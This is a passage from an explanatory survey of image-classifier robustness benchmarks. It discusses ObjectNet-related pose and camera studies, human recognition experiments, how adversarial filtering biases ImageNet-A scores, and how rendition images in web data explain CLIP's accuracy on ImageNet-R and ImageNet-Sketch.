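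They also tested how two changes combine. If a network recognises 80% of objects after a turn and 70% after a change in size, and the two effects are independent, it should recognise 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% after both. This rule predicted the accuracy of most networks well. Turning objects around all three axes and changing their size lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points compared with usual poses. Several moderate changes together, as in an ObjectNet photograph, can therefore lower accuracy by a large amount.

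Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people the same kind of test. They rendered 51 objects without any background, both upright and turned, and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright (%) | Turned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
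| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |

Given enough time, people recognised objects just as accurately when they were turned. After a 40-millisecond glimpse, people did about as well as the networks, but Ollikka and colleagues found that the two groups made different mistakes. All five networks classified a turned stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape.

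The test is somewhat biased against networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the turned pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and they drew the wrong answer options from its guesses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the turned pictures that EfficientNet got right, compared with 54.2% on the rest. A drop of about 20 points therefore remains even without the pictures chosen for failure.

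Models that handle both images and text varied much more. Accuracy on turned objects was 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus, 84.8% for GPT-4o and 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini was nearly as accurate as people with unlimited time. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the Gemini result showed that difficulty with unusual poses is not a fixed limit of neural networks.

### Changing only the light and the camera

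Phone cameras and indoor light could also account for part of ObjectNet's drop. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) isolated these factors by photographing ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room, which kept the object, pose, background and label the same. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures.

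The table gives accuracy on the test part for four of the networks. "Best setting" means the manual camera setting with the highest accuracy.

| Network | Original pictures (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | All manual settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
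| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points, more than the networks lost on ObjectNet, although nothing in the pictures had changed. With the best setting it lost only 6. The largest networks, which were also trained on far more images, lost much less. Training on digitally altered pictures, a common way to make networks more robust, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on artificial noise and blur from 51.0% to 57.4% but left its accuracy on ImageNet-ES at about 49%.

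The 54 points are not an estimate of how much phone cameras lower accuracy on ObjectNet. A bright screen in a dark room is an unusual subject, and automatic exposure may handle an ordinary kitchen much better. ObjectNet's workers also confirmed that each photograph was not too blurry. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen gives off its own light and cannot show how light falls on a solid object.

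*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a follow-up set, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the set uses printed pictures, which reflect the light in the room, and six kinds of lighting instead of two. The prints are still flat, though. The two sets show that the camera and the light cannot be assumed harmless. This matters for ObjectNet because Barbu and colleagues neither varied them at random nor held them fixed.

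### Photographs that nobody planned

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari) introduces VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 images in 200 ImageNet classes. Blind people took the photographs to find out what was in front of them. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari score networks by multi-label accuracy, so clutter lowers the scores less than it does in ObjectNet.

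Crowd workers had recorded the flaws in most of these photographs. Of the photographs with such records, more than half are badly framed and about a third are blurred. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models and found that they struggled with the flawed images. But the flaws were not assigned at random, so a lower score on blurred images does not cleanly measure the effect of blur. A blurred photograph may also be badly framed, and people may photograph some objects from closer up than others. The set is closer to real use than ObjectNet but offers less control.

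The same study measured how much images of the same class differ from one another. For 73 classes that appear in all the sets compared, it used four networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between images of the same class. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 were about equally varied. VizWiz-Classification was more varied than both, and ObjectNet was slightly more varied still. By this measure, the random instructions produced the variety that Barbu and colleagues wanted.

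### How well people recognise the photographs

Measuring human accuracy on ObjectNet helps show whether networks score low because the images are hard even for people. In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, seven people who were asked which objects were present in a photograph answered correctly about 95% of the time. Most of the images they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class or views that hid the object's shape. Borji points out that listing the objects in a scene is a different task from naming a single isolated object. It is probably also easier than the networks' task, since a person who lists everything doesn't have to guess which object the label refers to.

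*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) compared the two datasets more carefully. Four of the six researchers had also worked on ObjectNet. The team took 2,500 images from each dataset, in the same 50 classes, and cropped them to the object. Each image appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. The viewer then chose one of the 50 class names. In the main experiment, online workers gave 200,382 answers for 4,771 images.

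The team measured an image's difficulty by the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the viewers recognised it. By this measure, the two datasets contain nearly the same mix of easy and hard images, and people were equally accurate on both. In a smaller laboratory experiment, 12 people were right almost every time when they had 10 seconds. Online workers scored about 10 points lower, probably because they were more distracted.

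Networks did have a gap on the same cropped images, and it was wider on the images that people needed longer to recognise. This is stronger evidence that clutter is not the whole explanation than Borji's test provided, because Mayo and colleagues cropped the ImageNet pictures too. It also distinguishes ObjectNet from ImageNetV2, where much of the drop came from images that people selected less often. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap on easy images but barely narrowed it on hard ones. CLIP was the main exception and came closest to people.

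It is still unclear why some images take longer to recognise than others. Mayo and colleagues noticed that the hard ones often had poor lighting, hidden parts or an atypical object. But they found no correlation between viewing times for the ImageNet pictures and the sixteen factors that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotated, including pose and background.

The equal human scores apply to cropped objects from 50 classes that the team chose because they were dissimilar. With the cropped images, people didn't have to find the object among the other things in the room, as they would in a full ObjectNet photograph.

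## ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them

Whereas Barbu and colleagues told people how to take unusual photographs for ObjectNet, Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by searching existing photographs and keeping only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. This method is called adversarial filtration. Many networks that recognise over 90% of ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes score below 5% on ImageNet-A. Filtering guarantees part of this drop, so the score alone doesn't measure how hard the photographs are.

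### How Hendrycks and colleagues built the set

The team first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. It left out rare classes, classes that have changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that tend to overlap ("bee" and "honeycomb").

The candidate photographs of these classes came from three sources: iNaturalist, where users' labels identified the animals; Flickr, where users' tags identified the objects; and DuckDuckGo search results. The selection had four steps.

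1. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network that could choose only among those 200. If any crop got the right answer, the team discarded the photograph.
2. The team also discarded a photograph if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which removed the near misses.
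3. Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were very common. The team kept at most 15 examples of each.
4. People picked clear, high-quality photographs of a single class from the remaining shortlist. Graduate students did the labelling over several months.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. A first filter left 8,925, and the shortlist had 1,452. People chose 80 from the shortlist, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded, although they could have chosen hundreds more. If the first filter mainly removed dragonflies that the networks recognised, then most dragonfly photographs on iNaturalist were not hard for the networks.

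### Unmodified photographs and altered pixels

The paper calls its images "natural adversarial examples". The term "adversarial example" usually refers to a picture with an adversarial perturbation, but the photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, and the classifier's errors come from what they show. Both kinds of image are chosen to make a particular model fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attacker who can submit any picture has no need to calculate pixel changes, because photographs that resemble known errors will do. Defences against pixel changes also do not carry over. A ResNet-50 trained to resist them scored 1.7% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than one with ordinary training. (The team used a similar method to build ImageNet-O, 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one of them.)

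### Accuracy of ResNet-50 and other networks

Hendrycks and colleagues released their paper in 2019 but did not publish it at a conference until 2021, so the table covers networks from 2012 to 2020. Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
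| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

The team trained the ResNet-50 in the table from scratch. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard pretrained ResNet-50 scores 0.00%. The difference of 2.2 points is a rough measure of how many failures were peculiar to one training run. It is small partly because the filter had already removed the near misses, which a second network would often have classified correctly.

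More training data helped somewhat. A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures in 21,000 classes reached 11.4% accuracy. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. A ResNet-50 trained on 80% of the photographs still scored below 2% on the other 20%. On ObjectNet, by contrast, training on eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by 10 points. The failures in ImageNet-A probably have no simple feature in common, and the limit of 15 examples per confusion would have made them even more varied.

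### Why the networks fail

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of error. Networks may predict a class even when its defining parts are missing. One classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although there was no pumpkin in the picture. They rely heavily on colour and texture, so they may classify a black and white dragonfly as a skunk. They also associate objects with their usual surroundings, such as shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders. They apply some categories too broadly, counting shadows as sundials. Their predictions can also change erratically with the framing, and different pictures of one swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

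These are observations, and the paper does not count how often each cause occurs. Li and colleagues tested one of them, the background, after noticing that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, in cluttered scenes or in odd places, such as stingrays on a beach. In 100 photographs, they highlighted the areas that most influenced a network's prediction. In about 70% of the network's errors, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

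Volunteers then cropped 7,373 of the photographs to the object, and the pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping also enlarges the object, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with objects at roughly their original size and got 16.9%. They attribute about 17 points of the gain to removing the background and the other 8 to enlarging the object.

The 17-point gain is probably a slight overestimate. The filter selected these pictures because this network failed on them, so almost any change to the pictures or the network would let it get some of them right. Retraining the network gave 2.2%, and using larger pictures with some extra training gave 3.9%, which suggests this effect accounts for only a few points. Networks that were not used in the filtering also gained a lot from the crops. ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) rose from 5.9% to 34.8%, and the best network in the comparison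 rose from 44.7% to 59.6%.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that changing backgrounds during training also substantially improves accuracy on ImageNet-A. Misleading backgrounds and small objects therefore contribute to the low scores, but even the best network failed on 40% of the cropped objects.

### What filtering does to a score

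Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary images right, and someone keeps only the 100 it gets wrong. The network scores 0% on those 100, and any other network's score depends on how many of them it also gets wrong.

| Network | Accuracy on all 1,000 images | Errors shared with the filter | Score on the 100 filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 90% | 10 | 90% |
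| Equally accurate, mostly the same errors | 90% | 80 | 20% |
| More accurate, errors all shared | 92% | 80 | 20% |

The first three networks are equally good, yet they score 0%, 90% and 20%. If the second network had been the filter, it would have scored 0% and the first one 90%. The fourth network is better, but it scores the same as the third. A network's score on a filtered test set therefore rises with both its accuracy and its difference from the filter, and we can't separate the two effects from one score.

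The general rule is

score = (share of all images that the filter gets wrong and the other network gets right) / (share that the filter gets wrong)

Real networks fall between these cases. The ImageNet networks that Mania and colleagues compared had an average accuracy of 75.6% and an average agreement of 85%. If two networks have exactly these figures, only one of them is right on 15% of the images, and each network is right on half of those. The filter is therefore wrong and the other network right on 7.5% of all images. Since the filter is wrong on 24.4% of all images, the other network's accuracy on the images that the filter got wrong is 7.5/24.4, or 31%. If their errors were independent, it would be 75.6%. Filtering can thus lower the accuracy of an equally good network by about 45 points, even though the pictures come from the same source.

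ImageNet-A seems to penalize classifiers for being similar to the filter used to choose its photographs. AlexNet scores higher than ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is much more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The difference is only 0.6 points, but with 7,500 photographs that is about three standard errors. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the filter's design, which would explain why it shares more of the filter's errors.

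### The bend in the trend of models

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, accuracy on the new images rises steadily with accuracy on the original ones, but on ImageNet-A Taori and colleagues found what they call a "knee". Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original images of the 200 classes score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on the original images comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

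Filtering alone would produce such a bend. Take the 90% filter again, and suppose that each network correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. A network weaker than the filter fails on all 100 filtered images and scores 0%. A network with 91% accuracy gets 10 of them right and scores 10%, and one with 92% scores 20%. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 90% adds 10 points on the filtered set, because that set is a tenth the size of the original. This is close to the observed rate, although the example involves no distribution shift.

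Real networks depart slightly from this strict order, so those below the bend score above zero. ResNet-50 is wrong on about 24% of the full validation set. If a weaker network is right and ResNet-50 wrong on 5% of all images, which is near the top of the usual range that Mania and Sra found, the weaker network scores about 5/24, or 21%, on ResNet-50's errors. The weaker networks score only 1% to 3% on ImageNet-A. Either the strict filter, with its ten crops and confidence limit, explains the difference, or the photographs are harder than ImageNet's in other ways. Testing the networks on the unfiltered downloads would help separate the two explanations.

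### Filtering without a change of source

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of filtering, because it filters ImageNet itself. Its algorithm, AFLite, repeatedly trains simple classifiers on features from a large network, in this case EfficientNet-B7, and removes the images whose labels they predict easily. It stopped when 40% of ImageNet was left. Accuracy was much lower on the filtered validation set than on the standard one, even for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Selection alone caused this drop, since no new photographs were added.

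The most thorough study of the bias, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), concerns language. It filtered four test sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger models generally left harder questions. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

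The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model ranked lower when it was the filter, often by several places, and none ranked higher. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is expected when all models score close to chance, since a few answers can then change the order. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. The researchers recommend testing many models and not using the filter model to measure the new set's difficulty.

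This advice matters for some of the conclusions about ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues compared training methods mostly on ResNet-50, the same architecture as the filter. The best method, which pastes parts of one training picture into another, reached 7.3% accuracy, and training on pictures with the textures of artworks raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The team concluded that such methods do little for robustness and that changing the architecture helps more, since a Res2Net-50 reached 14.6%. But a new architecture may gain partly because it no longer shares the filter's errors. A second test set, filtered with a different type of network, would show how much of the advantage remains. The team's two filter networks do not provide this check, because both are ResNet-50s.

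### The case for filtering

Networks that recognise more than 90% of ordinary pictures make few errors to study, and searching for more by hand is slow. The filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 1,452 before people selected from them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that if they had filtered ImageNet's own test images instead, some classes would have had none left.

The failures also transfer to networks that were not used in the filtering. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with about 90% on ordinary pictures. If the failures had been random quirks of one ResNet-50, the two scores would have been about the same. Even DeiT-base, a vision transformer that lacks the convolutions used in the other networks, failed on 72% of the photographs. This is good evidence that networks trained on ImageNet share weaknesses, even though the filter exaggerates how severe these are for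 any one network.

People do much better than networks on these photographs, but still find them harder than ordinary ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues tested two people on 600 pictures from a version of ImageNet-A in which the objects fill a normal share of the frame and ResNet-50 still fails. Both people had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures (two other volunteers had not, and dropped out). They scored 79.5% and 76.7% on the 600 pictures, while the best network scored 49.6% on the whole version. So the filter selected some pictures that are hard for anyone, along with many that are hard mainly for networks.

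The steep rise above the bend makes ImageNet-A useful for separating strong networks whose ordinary scores are nearly equal. It also means that better networks close the gap quickly. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift, since progress on the unfiltered sets has been slower even though their initial drops were smaller.

### Which of the five questions the set fails

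ImageNet-A fails the selection question by design, because its makers chose every photograph based on a model's response. It also fails the requirement that only one property change, because the websites, backgrounds and object sizes all differ from ImageNet's, and the filter favours whatever combination of them causes a ResNet-50 to fail.

The labels are a smaller concern, since Guo found no clear sign that they are worse than ImageNet's. Using only 200 classes does no harm as long as the comparison uses ImageNet's pictures of those same classes. The score also depends on how an evaluator crops or enlarges the pictures.

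For networks trained only on ImageNet, it is reasonable to assume that the training data contains no such photographs. Li and colleagues warn that larger collections from the internet may come from sources similar to ImageNet-A's, so a model trained on them could score well partly because its training data included the same kinds of photographs, or even the same ones.

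## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings, paintings and other depictions

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, whereas ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A consist almost entirely of photographs of real objects. Networks trained on ImageNet lose roughly 40 to 55 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Models trained on images from the web lose far less, largely because the web contains many drawings.

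### How Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R

People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and even chimpanzees can recognise some drawn shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite these findings as their reason for building ImageNet-R. They searched for images by combining class names with words such as "graffiti", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". One task in *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of tasks for training models on images and text, is to choose the style of an ImageNet-R image from 15 options, including painting, cartoon, sculpture, embroidery, sticker and "misc".

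The ImageNet-R team chose 200 classes partly by how easily it could find renditions of them, which was easy for strawberries, for example, but not for radiators. Crowd workers and graduate students then checked the images, and the paper does not describe using a classifier to filter them. So, unlike on ImageNet-A, low accuracy on ImageNet-R does not come from selecting images that a classifier got wrong.

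### What ImageNet-Sketch contains

Wang and colleagues downloaded 100 Google results for each class and removed the unsuitable ones by hand. Their paper and the dataset's page, *ImageNet Sketch*, both give a total of 50,000 images, but TensorFlow's copy has 50,889. The paper's results also support the larger number, since AlexNet got 6,123 images right and scored 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,850. The figure of 50,000 is probably a rounded description of the design.

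"Sketch-like", the term Wang and colleagues used, is a safer description of the ImageNet-Sketch images than "hand-drawn". Later papers often call them hand-drawn, as *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) does. Wang and colleagues checked what each picture showed, but they describe no check of how it was made. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the images by hand and classed 49 as natural images. They based this on texture, so some of the 49 may be very detailed drawings.

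### Overlap between the two sets

ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the "pirate ship" class, which Wang's team had collected incorrectly. They do not say how many drawings they kept. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51 images per class, so it could supply at most about 10,000 images for ImageNet-R's other 199 classes, or a third of ImageNet-R.

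*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* describes ImageNet-Sketch as a semantic subset of ImageNet-R. This is roughly true of style, since sketches are one kind of rendition, but ImageNet-Sketch covers five times as many classes. The two datasets also share some drawings, so averaging their scores counts those images twice, and the two results are not independent evidence.

### The first results

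The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, with the original ImageNet images of the same 200 classes as the baseline.

| Network | Original images (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial perturbations | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
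| ResNet-50, trained with artwork styles | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 93.8 | 42.5 | 51.3 |
| The same, first trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 20.1 |

AugMix combines simple alterations of the training pictures. DeepAugment, which the team introduced in the same paper, passes the pictures through an image-processing network with scrambled internal values. Together they raised accuracy by 10.7 points. The team took this as evidence against the view that such methods cannot help with natural shifts. It also concluded that the results support the texture bias hypothesis, which holds that networks rely too much on surface texture. It reasoned that renditions have unusual textures and that the successful methods distort texture.

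This second conclusion is weaker. The methods also distort colours and outlines, and renditions differ from photographs in all of these respects. Even the best ResNet-50 still had a gap of 45 points. (The network with adversarial training had a smaller gap only because it did so badly on the original images.)

Wang and colleagues started from AlexNet, which scored 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Its top-1 accuracy was about 44 points lower than on the ImageNet validation set. The team then trained AlexNet further with small additional classifiers that predict the object from a single spot in an early layer. This training adjusts the network so that these classifiers fail but it still classifies the whole image correctly, which should push it to rely on larger shapes.

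Accuracy rose only slightly, to 13.1%, so the new network still misclassified most of the test set. It got 1,617 images right that AlexNet had missed, but missed 1,098 that AlexNet had got right. Wang and colleagues found some AlexNet errors that fit their theory. AlexNet had mistaken a stethoscope for a hook and an Afghan hound for a mop, perhaps because of the stethoscope's curve and the hound's fur. But the new network mistook three drawings of keyboards for crossword puzzles, two of which had missing keys.

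### What changes besides texture

A black-and-white sketch of a lemon lacks the fruit's yellow colour as well as its texture. It probably has a blank background, so a classifier can't use a fruit bowl or a kitchen as a clue. Lines mark the object's edges, whereas in a photograph an edge is usually a change in brightness or colour. Cartoons can also change an object's shape, for example by enlarging a dog's eyes and shrinking its body.

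Some of these differences could make the images easier. A blank background cannot mislead a network as the cluttered scenes in ImageNet-A do, and an artist who wants people to recognise an animal will often draw it whole and from a typical angle. The accuracy gap reflects the net effect of all these differences, and neither set has annotations that would let researchers separate them.

ImageNet-R also mixes different kinds of rendition. Photographs of a plush toy, an embroidered bird or an origami frog show a solid object with ordinary light, shadows and rich texture, but the texture is that of fabric or paper. A tattoo appears on real skin. A single score for the set therefore averages over shifts that may have little in common.

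The labels also mean something different in ImageNet-R. A toy lion is not a lion under any dictionary definition of the animal, although most people shown the toy would say "lion". ImageNet's annotators worked from WordNet definitions, while the ImageNet-R workers were asked to find renditions. ImageNetV2 was meant to exclude museum models from its great white sharks, but in ImageNet-R a sculpture of a shark is a correct example. ImageNet also has a separate class for teddy bears, so there is some reason for a network that can choose among all 1,000 classes to label a plush panda a teddy. Part of the gap may therefore come from the change in what the labels mean, rather than from a failure to recognise the shape.

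Drawings are not necessarily harder to classify for a network trained on them. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) compares models trained on colour photographs from the ten-class dataset STL10 with models trained on a line-drawing version (STL10-Line). The model trained on photographs scored 68.8% on photographs and 16.7% on drawings. The model trained on drawings scored 62.6% on drawings and 10.7% on photographs, which is about chance level. Most of the drop in accuracy in this experiment comes from the mismatch between training and test images, since the drawings contain enough information to identify most of the objects.

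### Rare in ImageNet, common on the web

ImageNet's annotators mostly followed their instruction to reject drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2024 by labelling 1,000 images from each test set. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They labelled mixed cases, such as a tattoo with the hand or back clearly visible, as ambiguous.

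| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| ImageNetV2 | 945 | 5 | 50 |
| ImageNet-A | 974 | 7 | 19 |
| ObjectNet | 917 | 2 | 81 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |

They then trained a classifier on similar labels and estimated that 1.2% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. To see whether these few images matter, they trained ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that the classifier judged to be natural, and on smaller subsets of them. These networks did about as well on every test set as networks trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. So both rendition sets contain a kind of picture that is unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet.

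It is much less certain that ImageNet-R is a distribution shift for models trained on web images. Training on Instagram images raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 33 points, while training a ResNet-50 on ten times as many ImageNet images raised its accuracy by only 1 point. Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for the Instagram-trained network without seeing the Instagram images.

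A copy of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, scores 62.9% on ImageNet's validation set, 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 73.5% on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 77.2%, 27.6% and 39.8%. CLIP is therefore worse than the ResNet at ImageNet's own photographs but far better at renditions. Either it has learned more general concepts from its varied data, or it has seen many renditions in training. Because LAION-400M is public, it is possible to check these explanations against the training data.

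### Removing only the similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to decide between these explanations, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 1% of ImageNet-R images in LAION-400M. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in LAION, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it. This correlation may not be causal, since drawings that resemble many others may also be easier to classify.

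The team therefore removed similar images and trained CLIP again. It measured the similarity s(t, x) between a test image t and a training image x by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model computes for them. For each test image, the limit was the similarity of the closest ImageNet training image:

limit(t) = the largest s(t, x) among all x in ImageNet's training set

The team deleted every web image that was more similar to any test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet. For example, if the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a magpie had a similarity of 0.6, the team deleted every web image with a higher similarity to that sketch. All the models trained on a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, plus ImageNet's training images.

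| Web images removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing training images similar to one rendition set also lowered accuracy on the other, as expected from their overlap, but the losses were small. CLIP still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas a network trained on ImageNet with the same validation accuracy would score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similar training images do not explain most of CLIP's advantage and that the scale and diversity of its data must matter more.

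The experiment removed sketches that closely resembled a test image, such as a sketch of a dog in the same style, but kept many sketches of other things. CLIP could still learn from these what a sketch looks like, a gap the team partly recognised. Removing every rendition would have required a classifier for renditions, and in 2023 the team doubted that anyone could define renditions clearly enough to build one.

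### Removing every rendition

A year later, several of the same researchers built that classifier. One of them labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and two others relabelled 3,000 of them. The majority vote matched the original label for 93% of those 3,000. The team set thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images selected from a validation sample were of the intended kind. They ended up with 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

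The classifier also revealed the problem with the earlier experiment. After the team removed everything too similar to the six test sets, at least 11 million renditions remained in the data.

In the new experiment, the team trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The seven are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in several styles. "Cleaned" means the team used its classifier to keep only clear renditions in the test sets.

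| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions falls by almost half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The second row is the most informative because it differs from the first only in replacing natural images with renditions, and accuracy on renditions nearly doubles. The third row, a random sample of LAION, also contains many ambiguous images, so it differs from the first in two ways.

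The team did not control which objects appear in each collection, so the renditions could have helped partly because they happened to show more of the tested classes. In that case, accuracy on photographs of much the same classes would probably have risen as well, but it rose by only 0.4 points.

The classifier must also have missed some renditions. Judging by the error rate on the hand-labelled test images, about a million of the 57 million "natural" images are really ambiguous or renditions. That is under 2%, whereas the classifier put 11% of ImageNet's own training images in one of these two groups. Any such images would help the first model, so the true effect of seeing no renditions may be slightly larger than the table shows.

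Cleaning the test sets lowered the first model's accuracy by 4 points but the third model's by only 1. One reason is that the original sets contain some photographs, which a model trained on photographs can recognise. But the strict filter discarded nearly half of ImageNet-R and a third of ImageNet-Sketch, and it tended to keep the images with the flattest textures. The remaining images may therefore look less like photographs than a typical rendition does.

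### How much CLIP still generalises

CLIP trained only on natural images still averaged 22% accuracy, far above guessing. The team also found that models with more natural images in their training data needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. A network evidently learns something about drawings from photographs, though much less efficiently than from drawings. After adjusting for ordinary accuracy, the team found that this CLIP did about as well on renditions as networks trained on ImageNet.

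Training on one kind of rendition also helps with others. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports experiments in which CLIP was trained on some of DomainNet's styles and tested on a style missing from its training data. More varied training styles generally gave better results, and clip art and sketches each helped most with the other. Even with varied training data, CLIP remained behind a model trained on similar examples of the tested classes. These results help reconcile the experiments of 2023 and 2024. Deleting the sketches closest to the test images leaves other sketches and clip art, and a model can combine what it learns from them with what it learns about the object from photographs.

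The largest training set in the 2024 experiment had 57 million images, far fewer than the original CLIP's 400 million. The relative loss was stable between 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders cannot count the renditions in them. In LAION, renditions make up at least 8% of the images, and probably closer to 14%.

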